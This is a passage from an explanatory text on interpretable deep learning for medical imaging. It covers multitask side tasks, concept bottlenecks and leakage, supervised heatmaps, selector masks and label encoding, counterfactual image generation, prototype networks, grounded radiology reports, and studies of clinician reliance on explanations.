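L = L_diagnosis + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_kL_k

L_diagnosis is the error on the main task (here, the risk of dying), each other L is the error on one side task, and each λ sets how much that side task counts. A weight w in the shared body receives the gradients of all the tasks at once:

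∂L/∂w = ∂L_diagnosis/∂w + λ₁ ∂L₁/∂w + … + λ_k ∂L_k/∂w

Suppose there is one side task with λ = 0.5, and the gradients for some weight are 0.2 from the diagnosis and −0.6 from the side task. The total is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training raises the weight, although the diagnosis alone would have lowered it. A hidden unit can thus develop because it helps predict the white blood cell count, and the risk output can then use it too.

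Caruana and colleagues trained their networks on samples of 2,000 patients and tested them on about 12,000 others. Among the fifth of patients that a standard network rated safest, 1.90% died, compared with 1.27% of the fifth that the new network rated safest. Part of this gain came from training the new network to rank patients by risk instead of predicting death directly. The side tasks themselves lowered the error at all five cut-offs the team tried, but the reduction was statistically significant at only three.

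*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), a longer account of the method, focuses solely on accuracy, not on whether people can understand what the network learned. The predicted lab results were a readable by-product that a hospital could have ignored. They wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem, since a network can predict blood counts well and still treat asthma as protective.

Even the gain in accuracy isn't guaranteed. In *Leveraging auxiliary measures*, Li, Zhu and Levy (2018) predicted the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber in 155 patients with high blood pressure. Their side task was to predict another measurement from the same scan, with a weight of 1 in the loss. The average squared error was 200, compared with 209 for a similar network without the side task, but both figures varied by about 30 between repeats, so the difference could easily be chance.

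### Parallel and serial layouts

Developers can connect the findings to the diagnosis in two ways. In a parallel layout, such as the pneumonia network, both branch off from the shared body. In a serial layout, the network computes the diagnosis from the findings:

parallel: findings ← shared body → diagnosis

serial: shared body → findings → diagnosis

A network that produces its findings and diagnosis in parallel can report the right findings but ignore them in its diagnosis. Suppose a network has two hidden units, one that responds to a lesion and one that responds to the lettering a cancer centre prints on its X-rays. One output outlines the lesion using only unit 1. The other uses only unit 2 and gives the probability of cancer as s(4h₂ − 2), where h₂ is the activation of unit 2 and s is the sigmoid function.

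| X-ray | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Outline | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, cancer centre | 1 | 1 | Correct | 0.88 |
| Lesion, other hospital | 1 | 0 | Correct | 0.12 |
| No lesion, cancer centre | 0 | 1 | None, correctly | 0.88 |
| No lesion, other hospital | 0 | 0 | None, correctly | 0.12 |

If all the training X-rays with lesions came from the cancer centre and all the others came from elsewhere, training would involve only the top and bottom rows. Both outputs do well on those, so training would not push the diagnosis towards unit 1. A radiologist who later saw an outline around a real lesion would have good reason to believe that the network had diagnosed cancer from it. Although the outline marks the lesion accurately, it is not a faithful explanation of the diagnosis.

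Caruana describes it as an advantage that an output can have small weights on hidden units it doesn't need, which lets some units specialise in one or a few tasks. This helps accuracy, but it also means that two outputs of the same network may rely on different hidden units, even when they share a body.

The side task may still make a shortcut less likely, because it ensures that the network has a good lesion detector to use for the diagnosis. A radiologist can't tell from the outline whether the diagnosis used that detector, but could find out by erasing the lettering and rerunning the network.

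### A lung-nodule network that reports five features

Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, built a network that judges whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is malignant and reports five features that radiologists look for: whether the nodule contains calcium, how sharp its margin is, how solid it is, how round it is, and how clearly it stands out. Its loss is the sum above, with five side losses. The data came from 897 cases in a public collection, in which up to four radiologists had rated each nodule.

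The side tasks raised the AUC for malignancy slightly, from 0.847 to 0.856, and the gain appeared in all four rounds of testing. The network was much better at some features than others, with an AUC of 0.93 for calcium but only 0.57 for roundness (guessing would give 0.50).

Shen and colleagues say the reported features help to explain the diagnosis. However, the network computes the malignancy score from the shared body directly and from an earlier layer of each feature's branch, not from the reported features. If a radiologist overruled the network on calcium, the score would stay the same.

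In one of their examples, the network correctly called a nodule benign but got four of the nodule's five features wrong. In another, it got all five features right for a benign nodule but called it malignant. A radiologist who checked the features before trusting the diagnosis would have doubted the correct answer and accepted the wrong one.

Shen and colleagues suggest adding more informative features, including size, location and spiculation (spikes radiating from the nodule's edge). This might improve the diagnoses, but it wouldn't ensure that the network used the features to make them. The "correct" diagnoses used in training are also uncertain, because the collection doesn't record which nodules proved to be cancer. The network instead learned to predict how suspicious the radiologists found each nodule.

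### A tissue map that a second network reads

A serial design produces the diagnosis from the findings alone. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes one built for Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with the AI company DeepMind. Its input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional picture of the retina made with infrared light. One network turns the scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, including healthy layers, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network receives only this map and suggests a diagnosis and how urgently a specialist should see the patient.

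The researchers trained the networks separately. For the mapping network, people outlined the tissues by hand in about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which was as much work as outlining 21 whole scans. The second network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral decision 5.5% of the time. The two best of eight human experts were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time when they saw only the scans. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%, so including the readable middle step did not reduce accuracy on this task.

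Having a separate mapping network also made a failure much easier to repair. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that the mapping network had mistaken the unfamiliar texture for extra layers of the retina. The researchers added 152 hand-outlined scans from the new device and retrained the mapping network, leaving the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of the 116 patients.

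The map explains only part of a referral. A clinician who sees that the map has missed some fluid knows that the second network had no direct information about it. But if the map is right and the referral looks wrong, the clinician can't tell which tissues most influenced the decision, because the second network is as hard to interpret as any other.

A map can also leave out too much. According to *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, dividing OCT scans into regions before classifying them may improve accuracy. Marking the boundaries worked better than replacing each layer with a flat colour, perhaps because the flat colours discarded detail. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that one label per point may not be enough for some other diseases.

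A later trial, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), tested the system on patients from British optometry practices and found more serious problems. The system could process the scans of only 204 of the 396 participants. Among those 204, it recommended referral for 96% of the people who needed it but correctly ruled out referral for only 20% of those who didn't (95% interval 8% to 37%).

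The team's full report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), compares the system with hospital experts and with its own preset referral rules. The system did worse against the experts, so much of its disagreement with them may have come from the rules that turn a diagnosis into a referral. If so, a perfect tissue map would not have prevented those errors.

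### Concept bottlenecks

The findings in a serial network can also be a short list of named features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck first predicts each finding and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted finding can change it and see how that affects the diagnosis.

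For example, a lung-nodule model might use two concepts, spiculation and size, each scored from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × spiculation + 1 × size − 1.5

For a nodule with a spiculation of 0.9 and a size of 0.5, the score is 1.8 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.8, which the S-shaped curve turns into a probability of 0.69. If a radiologist decides that the spikes are small blood vessels passing behind the nodule and sets spiculation to 0, the score becomes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and the probability falls to 0.27. In a parallel network, the same correction would change only the reported finding.

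Like an attribution that is true to the model, the correction shows how the output depends on the spiculation score, not what causes cancer.

Koh and colleagues tested bottlenecks on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table compares a bottleneck with an ordinary network and a parallel one. The knee error is the root mean squared error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

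| Network | Knee error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no findings | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Parallel side tasks | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, findings first and then diagnosis | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees and worse on birds. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the knee grade, which helps explain the first result. A bottleneck loses little accuracy when the findings almost define the answer, but it should lose more in diseases that doctors recognise partly from things they can't name.

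Training on named findings also made them easier to extract from the network. A linear probe can find only what a network happened to learn, and when Koh and colleagues fitted probes to the ordinary knee network, the average error in recovering the findings was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottlenecks.

Correcting just two of the ten predicted findings to match the recorded ones reduced the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But a program made these corrections using the dataset's labels, which came from the kind of assessment that also produced the grade. Koh and colleagues say that studies with real radiologists are needed to establish whether a radiologist and the model together do better than either alone.

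Correcting only some of the mistakes can also make a diagnosis worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines this risk. Suppose the lung-nodule model scores a large, smooth nodule 0.9 for spiculation and 0.1 for size, when the correct values are 0 and 1.

| Correction | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Size only | 1.3 | 0.79 |
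| Size and spiculation | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The two mistakes had partly cancelled out, so a doctor who corrected the size but didn't notice the spiculation would move the probability further from what the model gives when both findings are right.

### Leakage

A doctor who corrects a concept score assumes that it measures only the concept it is named after. Leakage breaks this assumption, because the score also carries other information about the answer. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), which builds a concept model for lung nodules, notes that leakage inflates accuracy and makes corrections less reliable. The concern is nearly as old as the term "concept bottleneck", and the paper traces it to work from 2021, including *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*

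Suppose one part of a model rates a nodule's spiculation, and another part diagnoses cancer from that rating alone, using the score 10 × spiculation − 8.5. Some of the training scans come from a cancer centre, where most spiculated nodules are malignant, and some from a general hospital, where most are scars. If the developers train both parts together, the model can learn to rate a spiculated nodule 0.95 when the scan looks like the cancer centre's and 0.75 when it doesn't.

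| Source of the spiculated nodule | Spiculation | Probability of cancer | Probability after a doctor sets spiculation to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| General hospital | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Most doctors would read both 0.95 and 0.75 as "spiculated", so the list of findings doesn't show the reason for the difference. The doctor's correction also has the wrong effect, because confirming a finding that the model had already reported triples the general hospital patient's probability of cancer.

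How strongly the side loss discourages leakage depends on λ. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no finding, lowering a spiculated nodule's spiculation score from 0.95 to 0.75 adds ln(0.95/0.75), or about 0.24, to the side loss. This still lowers the total loss if the diagnosis loss on that scan falls by more than 0.24λ, which is a substantial drop of 0.24 when λ is 1 but only 0.0024 when λ is 0.01.

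Some of Koh and colleagues' results look like leakage. When they reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 in the knee model, replacing its predicted findings with correct ones slightly increased the error. On birds, training both parts together with λ at 0.01 reduced the species error from 24.3% to 19.9%, although the attribute error fell only from 3.4% to 3.1%. That model predicted species from raw attribute scores, which can take any value and so have plenty of room for extra information. When the researchers converted those scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, the species error rose to 22.4% and corrections worked better. They suspect that this version was harder to train, which is also possible.

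### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently, so that the diagnosis part learns only from the radiologists' labels and can't learn to use the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. In the knee experiment, this version was slightly less accurate than the other bottlenecks before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten findings were corrected.

Developers can also round each score to 0 or 1 before the network uses it for the diagnosis. Rounding turns 0.95 and 0.75 into the same answer, but it also discards uncertainty, since 0.55 becomes a definite yes. Some leakage may remain, because ten yes-or-no findings can form 1,024 combinations, and a network trained as a whole could use some of the medically odd ones to encode extra information.

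A third option is to add a direct path from the image to the diagnosis for whatever the named findings miss. The remainder in Steerling's concept module does a similar job. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra path may also carry information about spiculation, so that changing the spiculation score no longer removes all of spiculation's influence on the diagnosis. They suggest penalising the path for duplicating the named findings.

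None of these remedies shows how much leakage is left. *Certified, Not Explained* cites 2025 work by Makonnen and colleagues and by Parisini and colleagues that measures leakage between concepts and between the concepts and the answer. A hospital could run a cruder check by taking scans on which radiologists recorded identical findings and testing whether the concept scores still predict which hospital each scan came from. If they do, the scores contain information beyond the findings they are labelled with.

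Researchers disagree about whether leakage is bad, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it. There is a reasonable case for tolerating leakage when the list of findings is incomplete. For example, a nodule's location in the lung affects how likely it is to be cancer, so a model without a location concept would make better diagnoses if some of that information leaked through. But a doctor would see that information as part of the score for "spiculation". If the purpose is to explain the diagnosis, it seems much better to add location to the list, or to show whatever the list doesn't cover separately and label it as such.

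### The cost of labels

Concept bottlenecks need someone to label the findings in the training images, though not in new patients' images. Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck for grading knee X-rays did as well with about a quarter of the training data as an ordinary network did with all of it. The bottleneck needed fewer X-rays but more labels. Its roughly 9,100 X-rays each had ten findings and a grade, or about 100,000 labels in total, whereas the ordinary network needed only about 36,000 grades. Koh and colleagues argue that this can be a good trade in medicine, where another scan may be expensive or invasive and a doctor has to look at each image anyway.

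Labels can also be too unreliable to use. Shen and colleagues had to leave out spiculation and lobulation (a scalloped edge), two of the features most closely associated with malignancy, because some of the collection's ratings were inconsistent. They also reduced the radiologists' five- or six-point scales to yes or no, partly because the radiologists agreed much less on the full scales. If radiologists can't agree on how spiculated a nodule is, a network's spiculation score of 0.9 has no precise meaning.

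*Certified, Not Explained* mentions lung-nodule bottlenecks from 2024 to 2026 that need fewer labels because they learn their concepts from large CT networks or from loose prior knowledge. If the large network confuses blood vessels with spikes, the bottleneck will learn to report vessels as "spiculation". Developers would still need some scans labelled by radiologists to detect this error.

### Shortcuts inside a concept

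A bottleneck may still be vulnerable to shortcuts such as hospital lettering, even though its diagnosis depends only on named findings. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffling the backgrounds in the test pictures. The ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong, and the bottlenecks got 48% to 50% wrong. The bottlenecks did better because many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many types of background in training.

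Medical data may not offer this protection. If most patients with spiculated nodules went to the cancer centre, the centre's lettering would predict spiculation as well as cancer, and the network could learn to predict spiculation from the lettering. *Certified, Not Explained* cites a 2024 study finding that concept bottlenecks often ignore locality, so a concept's score can depend on unrelated parts of the image. A report of "spiculation: 0.9" doesn't show which part of the scan produced the score. A radiologist could erase the nodule's edge and check whether the score falls.

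## Can a network be trained to draw its own evidence?

A spiculation score gives a radiologist no image to compare with the scan. Some developers therefore add a visual side task, training the network to produce a heatmap, a mask, a redrawn scan or a matching example along with its diagnosis. As with named findings, the picture can be accurate without being the reason for the diagnosis.

### Heatmaps trained to match an outline

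Explanation supervision keeps the usual heatmap but adds a penalty during training when the heatmap falls outside the area an expert has marked:

L = L_diagnosis + α × L_exp

L_exp = 1 − (bright cells inside the marked area) / (all bright cells)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. If six of a heatmap's eight bright cells lie inside the radiologist's box, L_exp is 0.25.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, tested this on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have drawn boxes around abnormalities. They used Grad-CAM and counted the brightest half of each map as bright. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of a score, and they tried seven scores. Three used the difference between the network's raw scores for disease and no disease (the plain difference, its absolute value and its square).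 Three more used the same differences between probabilities, and the last was the raw disease score alone. They trained 224 networks, covering these scores, a baseline with no penalty, four values of α and seven diseases.

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. For pleural effusion, the example Faruqui and Dubey plot, peak accuracy was about 1% lower than with ordinary training. Median accuracy hardly changed as α rose from 0.25 to 1, although the average fell slightly and the results became more variable. The choice of score had a much larger effect on the heatmaps. The squared difference between raw scores placed the heatmaps most reliably, and the disease score alone did worst.

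As α rose, a larger share of the heatmap's total brightness fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps missed more boxes altogether. (A box counted as found if at least 1% of its area was bright, so diffuse heatmaps did well on this measure.)

The share of the brightest half that fell inside the boxes also got worse, even though by the paper's own formulas that share equals 1 − L_exp, which the penalty should increase. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that a weak penalty leaves the heatmaps broad and so more likely to overlap a box. But the formula itself may be the problem. A small change in a weight almost never moves a cell into or out of the brightest half, so L_exp as printed has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere and couldn't affect training. Their program presumably used the cells' actual brightness, which would help explain why only the measure based on brightness improved.

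A better-placed heatmap doesn't necessarily mean that the network is using better evidence, because a cell in a Grad-CAM map can respond to pixels outside its own square. Suppose the diagnosis depends entirely on the cell over the heart, and that cell responds to a hospital's lettering in the corner of the image. The heatmap lies inside the radiologist's box and the penalty is zero, but the diagnosis still depends on the lettering. The radiologist would be worse off than before, since an ordinary heatmap might have marked the corner.

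Faruqui and Dubey didn't test whether the diagnoses depended on the boxed areas. All their measures of explanation quality use the same kind of heatmap that the training adjusted. Their accuracy figures can't show whether the network relied on those areas either, because the test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays.

Ross and colleagues ran a more convincing test in 2017, using handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Penalising the network's sensitivity to the square restored most of the accuracy that an ordinary network lost. Explanation supervision can therefore change what a network relies on, but showing this requires test images in which the shortcut no longer works.

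### Masks from a selector network

A selector network learns to choose the evidence without an expert's outline. It reads the whole image and outputs a mask that hides most of the pixels. A second network, the predictor, makes the diagnosis from the pixels that remain. Developers train the two together to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of [log q(y | visible pixels) − λ × number of visible pixels]

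Here q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y, and λ sets the penalty for showing a pixel. INVASE works this way. *Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which instead fixes the number of visible pixels in advance. Once trained, a selector produces its mask in a single pass, unlike LIME or Kernel SHAP.

The mask can be unfaithful even in this serial layout, because its position also carries information. Suppose the selector shows the left half of the X-ray for every sick patient and the right half for every healthy one. The predictor can then diagnose perfectly from which half is visible, whatever that half contains. The selector has made the diagnosis from the full image and encoded it in the mask's position, a failure known as label encoding.

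Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this kind of training favours such codes. If the image fully determines the answer and there are at least as many pixels as possible answers, the best solution shows the predictor at most one pixel. For handwritten digits, the selector only has to assign a different pixel position to each of the ten digits. When the researchers limited L2X to one pixel, its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although no one could recognise a digit from a single pixel.

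In their test, EVAL-X, the researchers train a predictor on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, then measure its accuracy on images masked by the selector. The positions of random masks are unrelated to the answer, so the predictor has to learn from the pixels' values. Training a new network on the selector's masked images wouldn't expose the code, because that network could learn it too.

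Their fix, REAL-X, uses the same idea during training. The predictor learns only from randomly masked images, and the selector has to find pixels that help this predictor. The table shows the results on 10,000 test digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The researchers also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, again not far from guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the masks from four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by a version without the remedy at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

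These networks learned from recorded diagnoses, so their masks show which pixels predict the disease. To explain a model that a hospital already uses, developers would have to train the selector on that model's outputs instead.

### Codes that pass the test

A selector can also leave out a reason while showing something relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A selector could use the troponin result to choose the more useful image, then show that image but not the troponin result.

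*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) analyses a problem with this structure. In medical terms, suppose troponin, the heart scan and the X-ray are each abnormal in half of patients, independently of one another. If troponin is high, the heart scan alone predicts death or survival, with 90% accuracy. If troponin is normal, the X-ray alone does so, with the same accuracy. The selector can show only one input, so it shows the heart scan when troponin is high and the X-ray when it is normal.

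A doctor who knew only that the heart scan was abnormal would put the chance of death at 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. But the selector shows the heart scan only when troponin is high, so the chance is really 0.9. Puli and colleagues turn this gap into a definition. An explanation encodes the answer if

P(answer | values shown, choice of inputs) ≠ P(answer | values shown)

They prove that only explanations without such a code can get the best possible score under EVAL-X. But a selector that may show only one input can't reach that score here, and EVAL-X then scores the wrong explanation higher. The selector that hides troponin gets an average log-probability of −0.44, compared with −0.69 for one that always shows it, because troponin alone doesn't predict who dies. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found a similar weakness with film reviews, where explanations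 of ten word-pieces chosen to encode the predicted answer scored 83.7% under EVAL-X and escaped detection.

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter test, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for whatever the choice of inputs reveals beyond their values. It detected a code in REAL-X's explanations. The researchers made pictures from four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it always showed the relevant animal rather than the colour. REAL-X had always included the deciding input in the 2021 artificial tests, which did not limit it to one input, so a tight limit on the size of an explanation can bring the problem back. STRIPE-X depends on learned models and can be wrong when those models are.

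### Learned Shapley values

FastSHAP trains a network to output a Shapley value for every input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train it on random sets of inputs S with the loss

[v(S) − v(no inputs) − sum of φᵢ for the inputs in S]²

The φ's are the network's outputs, and v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone. A separate model, trained on randomly masked inputs to reproduce the original classifier's predictions, calculates v(S). Because the masks are random, they can't carry information from the explainer to that model. On census, bankruptcy and news data, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per case to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass.

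A list of the highest-scoring inputs can still make an answer look more certain than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this can happen with any method that scores inputs for or against one chosen answer, including FastSHAP, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. In its example, a discharge note records that a patient "denies chest pain", and the whole note implies a 55% chance of readmission. The word "denies" counts against readmission, so it gets a low score and drops off the list. The remaining words suggest a patient with chest pain and an 80% chance of readmission. The paper's alternative favours inputs that keep the probability of every answer close to what the full record gives.

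### Redrawing the scan

A generator, a network that produces images, can redraw a scan so that a classifier's diagnosis changes. The doctor compares the two pictures to see what made the difference. Adjusting the pixels freely until the answer flips would be useless, because changes too small to see can be enough, as with the dog and cat that became an airliner. Developers therefore train the generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In outline, the generator looks for a new image x′ that makes this sum small:

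(error in reaching the target diagnosis) + a × (how artificial x′ looks) + b × (difference between x′ and the original)

The weights a and b set the balance between changing the diagnosis, looking real and staying close to the patient's own image.

In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues, who had generated images of this kind in their COVID-19 study, published an audit of five skin-image classifiers. The classifiers distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from conditions that resemble it. The researchers generated versions of skin images that changed each classifier's prediction, and dermatologists described how the versions differed. Some differences were in signs that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, which should not affect the diagnosis. Like image sharpness,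 colour balance would not show up as a patch on a heatmap.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding and Cyclic Adversarial Generation*, redrew OCT scans of the retina by a different method. Their network splits each scan into a code of eight numbers for the type of disease and another code for the features of the individual eye. To make patient A's healthy retina look diseased, it combines A's individual code with the disease code of patient B:

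x′ = G(disease code of B, individual code of A)

G draws the image. During training, the network also swaps the codes back and is penalised if the result differs from A's original scan. This helps it preserve features such as the contour of A's retina.

The researchers trained the network on 8,000 scans from each of four classes and checked the redrawn scans with a separate classifier, which was 94.5% accurate on real scans. The classifier recognised the redrawn scans about as well as real ones, assigning the intended class to 92.64% of those changed from healthy to diseased and 93.73% of those changed from diseased to healthy.

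However, Xie and colleagues' generator learned from the recorded diagnoses, not from the separate classifier's predictions. Its images show the changes that typically distinguish the diseases in the dataset, but a classifier might respond to only one of them. DeGrave and colleagues were auditing particular classifiers, so they needed images that changed those classifiers' predictions.

The demand for realism creates another difficulty, because a discriminator learns to reject combinations that rarely occur in real images. If most X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, a generator that adds one will tend to add the other. Suppose the redrawn X-ray has both, and the predicted probability of a collapsed lung rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The radiologist sees two changes, one of them a proper sign of disease, and can't tell which one the classifier used.

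Editing one feature at a time can separate them. If adding only the drain gives 0.9 and adding only the collapse gives 0.1, the classifier relies on the drain. The swapped laterality markers in the COVID-19 study were an edit of this kind. But an X-ray with just one of the changes may look less natural, and a classifier's response to an unusual image is harder to interpret. The realistic picture is therefore better for suggesting features the classifier might use, which are better tested with single edits.

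### Prototype networks

A prototype network supports its diagnosis with examples, by showing parts of training images that resemble parts of the new one. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known design in 2019 for recognising birds. The network stores a set of prototypes, each of which is the activations for one patch of a training image. For a new image, it measures the distance d between each prototype and the closest patch, then converts it into a similarity:

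similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small number ε keeps the result finite when a patch matches a prototype exactly. The score for each answer is a weighted sum of the similarities. With ε = 0.0001, a lung nodule with a squared distance of 0.1 from a spiculated prototype and 1 from a smooth one has similarities of 2.40 and 0.69. If the weights for cancer are 1 and −0.5, the cancer score is 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05.

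Unlike a heatmap, this calculation is faithful, because the score depends only on the similarities. A doctor can also look up the patient whose scan supplied the prototype. The weakness is that two patches count as similar if their activations are close, and the network doesn't show whether they share a shape, a texture or the noise of a particular scanner. A radiologist who sees two spiculated nodules side by side will naturally assume that the spikes matched.

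Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that the network's similarity scores can differ greatly from a person's judgement of similarity. Noise too faint to notice could make a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly, and differences in image compression could also change the scores. The boundaries of a patch are also misleading, as are those of a cell in a Grad-CAM map.

Barnett and colleagues adapted the design to breast masses in 2021. Their prototypes represent types of margin, such as spiculated, and the network predicts malignancy from the margin scores. Training also uses radiologists' markings to penalise prototypes that respond to the wrong part of the image. Each similarity therefore has a medical name and a location. However, the name is subject to leakage, as in any concept bottleneck, and the location is open to the same doubts as a supervised heatmap. A researcher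 could check a match to a spiculated prototype by smoothing away the spikes in the image and seeing whether the similarity falls.

### Reports tied to boxes

A network can also write a radiology report and link its sentences to places in the image. Tanida and colleagues' 2023 system locates 29 anatomical regions on a chest X-ray, selects which to describe, and writes a sentence about each from that region's activations. MAIRA-2, which Bannur and colleagues presented in 2024, lists findings and gives the coordinates of one or more boxes for those it can locate. A radiologist can then check a finding such as "small left pleural effusion" by looking at the part of the image inside its box.

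MAIRA-2 draws a box where the finding is supposed to be, but the sentence describing the finding may be based on something other than the image. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model also uses the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and the notes on earlier scans. If the referring doctor wrote "suspected effusion", the model could repeat this in its report and draw a box where effusions usually collect. The sentence and the box would then agree, but both could be wrong. Giving the model the same X-ray with a different note would show how much the sentence depends on the note.

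Some sentences in radiology reports have no evidence in the current image. Radiologists often write that a finding is present "again" or has decreased, which nobody can tell from a single X-ray. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe how Ramesh and colleagues removed such words from the training reports so that a model that sees one image would not learn to invent comparisons. Wang and colleagues object that real reports need comparisons because doctors use them to follow diseases such as pneumonia. A model that compares two X-rays would need a box on each.

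The usual scores for written reports don't measure any of this. *A Survey on Deep Learning and Explainability for Automatic Report Generation from Medical Images* (Messina, Pino and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 papers and found that most relied on language measures that do not accurately capture medical correctness. A measure that counts shared words would rate "there is a pneumothorax" as close to "there is no pneumothorax". A proper test of a grounded report has to check that each sentence is true, that its box is in the right place, and that the sentence changes when someone edits the image inside the box.

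Boxes also help little with negative findings, which make up much of a normal report. "No pneumothorax" is a claim about both lungs, so there is no single place to mark, and a radiologist who wants to check it has to read the whole X-ray.

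## How do explanations change what clinicians decide?

A clinician who sees a heatmap, a prototype or a boxed finding still has to decide whether to follow the model. To learn how explanations affect that decision, researchers give clinicians cases with and without explanations and compare their answers. They measure several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse.

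### Trust, accuracy and overreliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether a clinician's answer moves towards the model's. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right.

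Suppose clinicians judge 100 yes-or-no cases with a model that is right in 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

When there are only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects the model's wrong answer chooses the right one. The explanations raise clinicians' accuracy from 78% to 82%, but they also increase overreliance, with clinicians accepting 14 of the model's 20 wrong answers instead of 10. Clinicians agree with the model more often, in 90 cases instead of 78, which improves their accuracy because the model is usually right.

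With a worse model it would not. If clinicians kept following right and wrong answers at the same rates, explanations would help only when the model was right more than two-thirds of the time. At a hospital where it was right in 60 cases out of 100, the explanations would lower accuracy from 71% to 69%. (Clinicians might become more suspicious of such a model, but only if they found out how often it was wrong.)

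In the example, a study that recorded only agreement would find that clinicians agree with the model in 12 more cases, but would miss that the model was wrong in four of them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found papers that claimed to measure reliance but recorded only how much people changed their decisions after seeing a prediction or explanation.

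### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Clinicians often do better with a model's prediction and an explanation than with no help, but the prediction alone might have helped them just as much. The fairest comparison is therefore between a prediction with an explanation and the same prediction without one.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs, first without help, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when the heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it included, as having a low risk of bias, and this was one of them.

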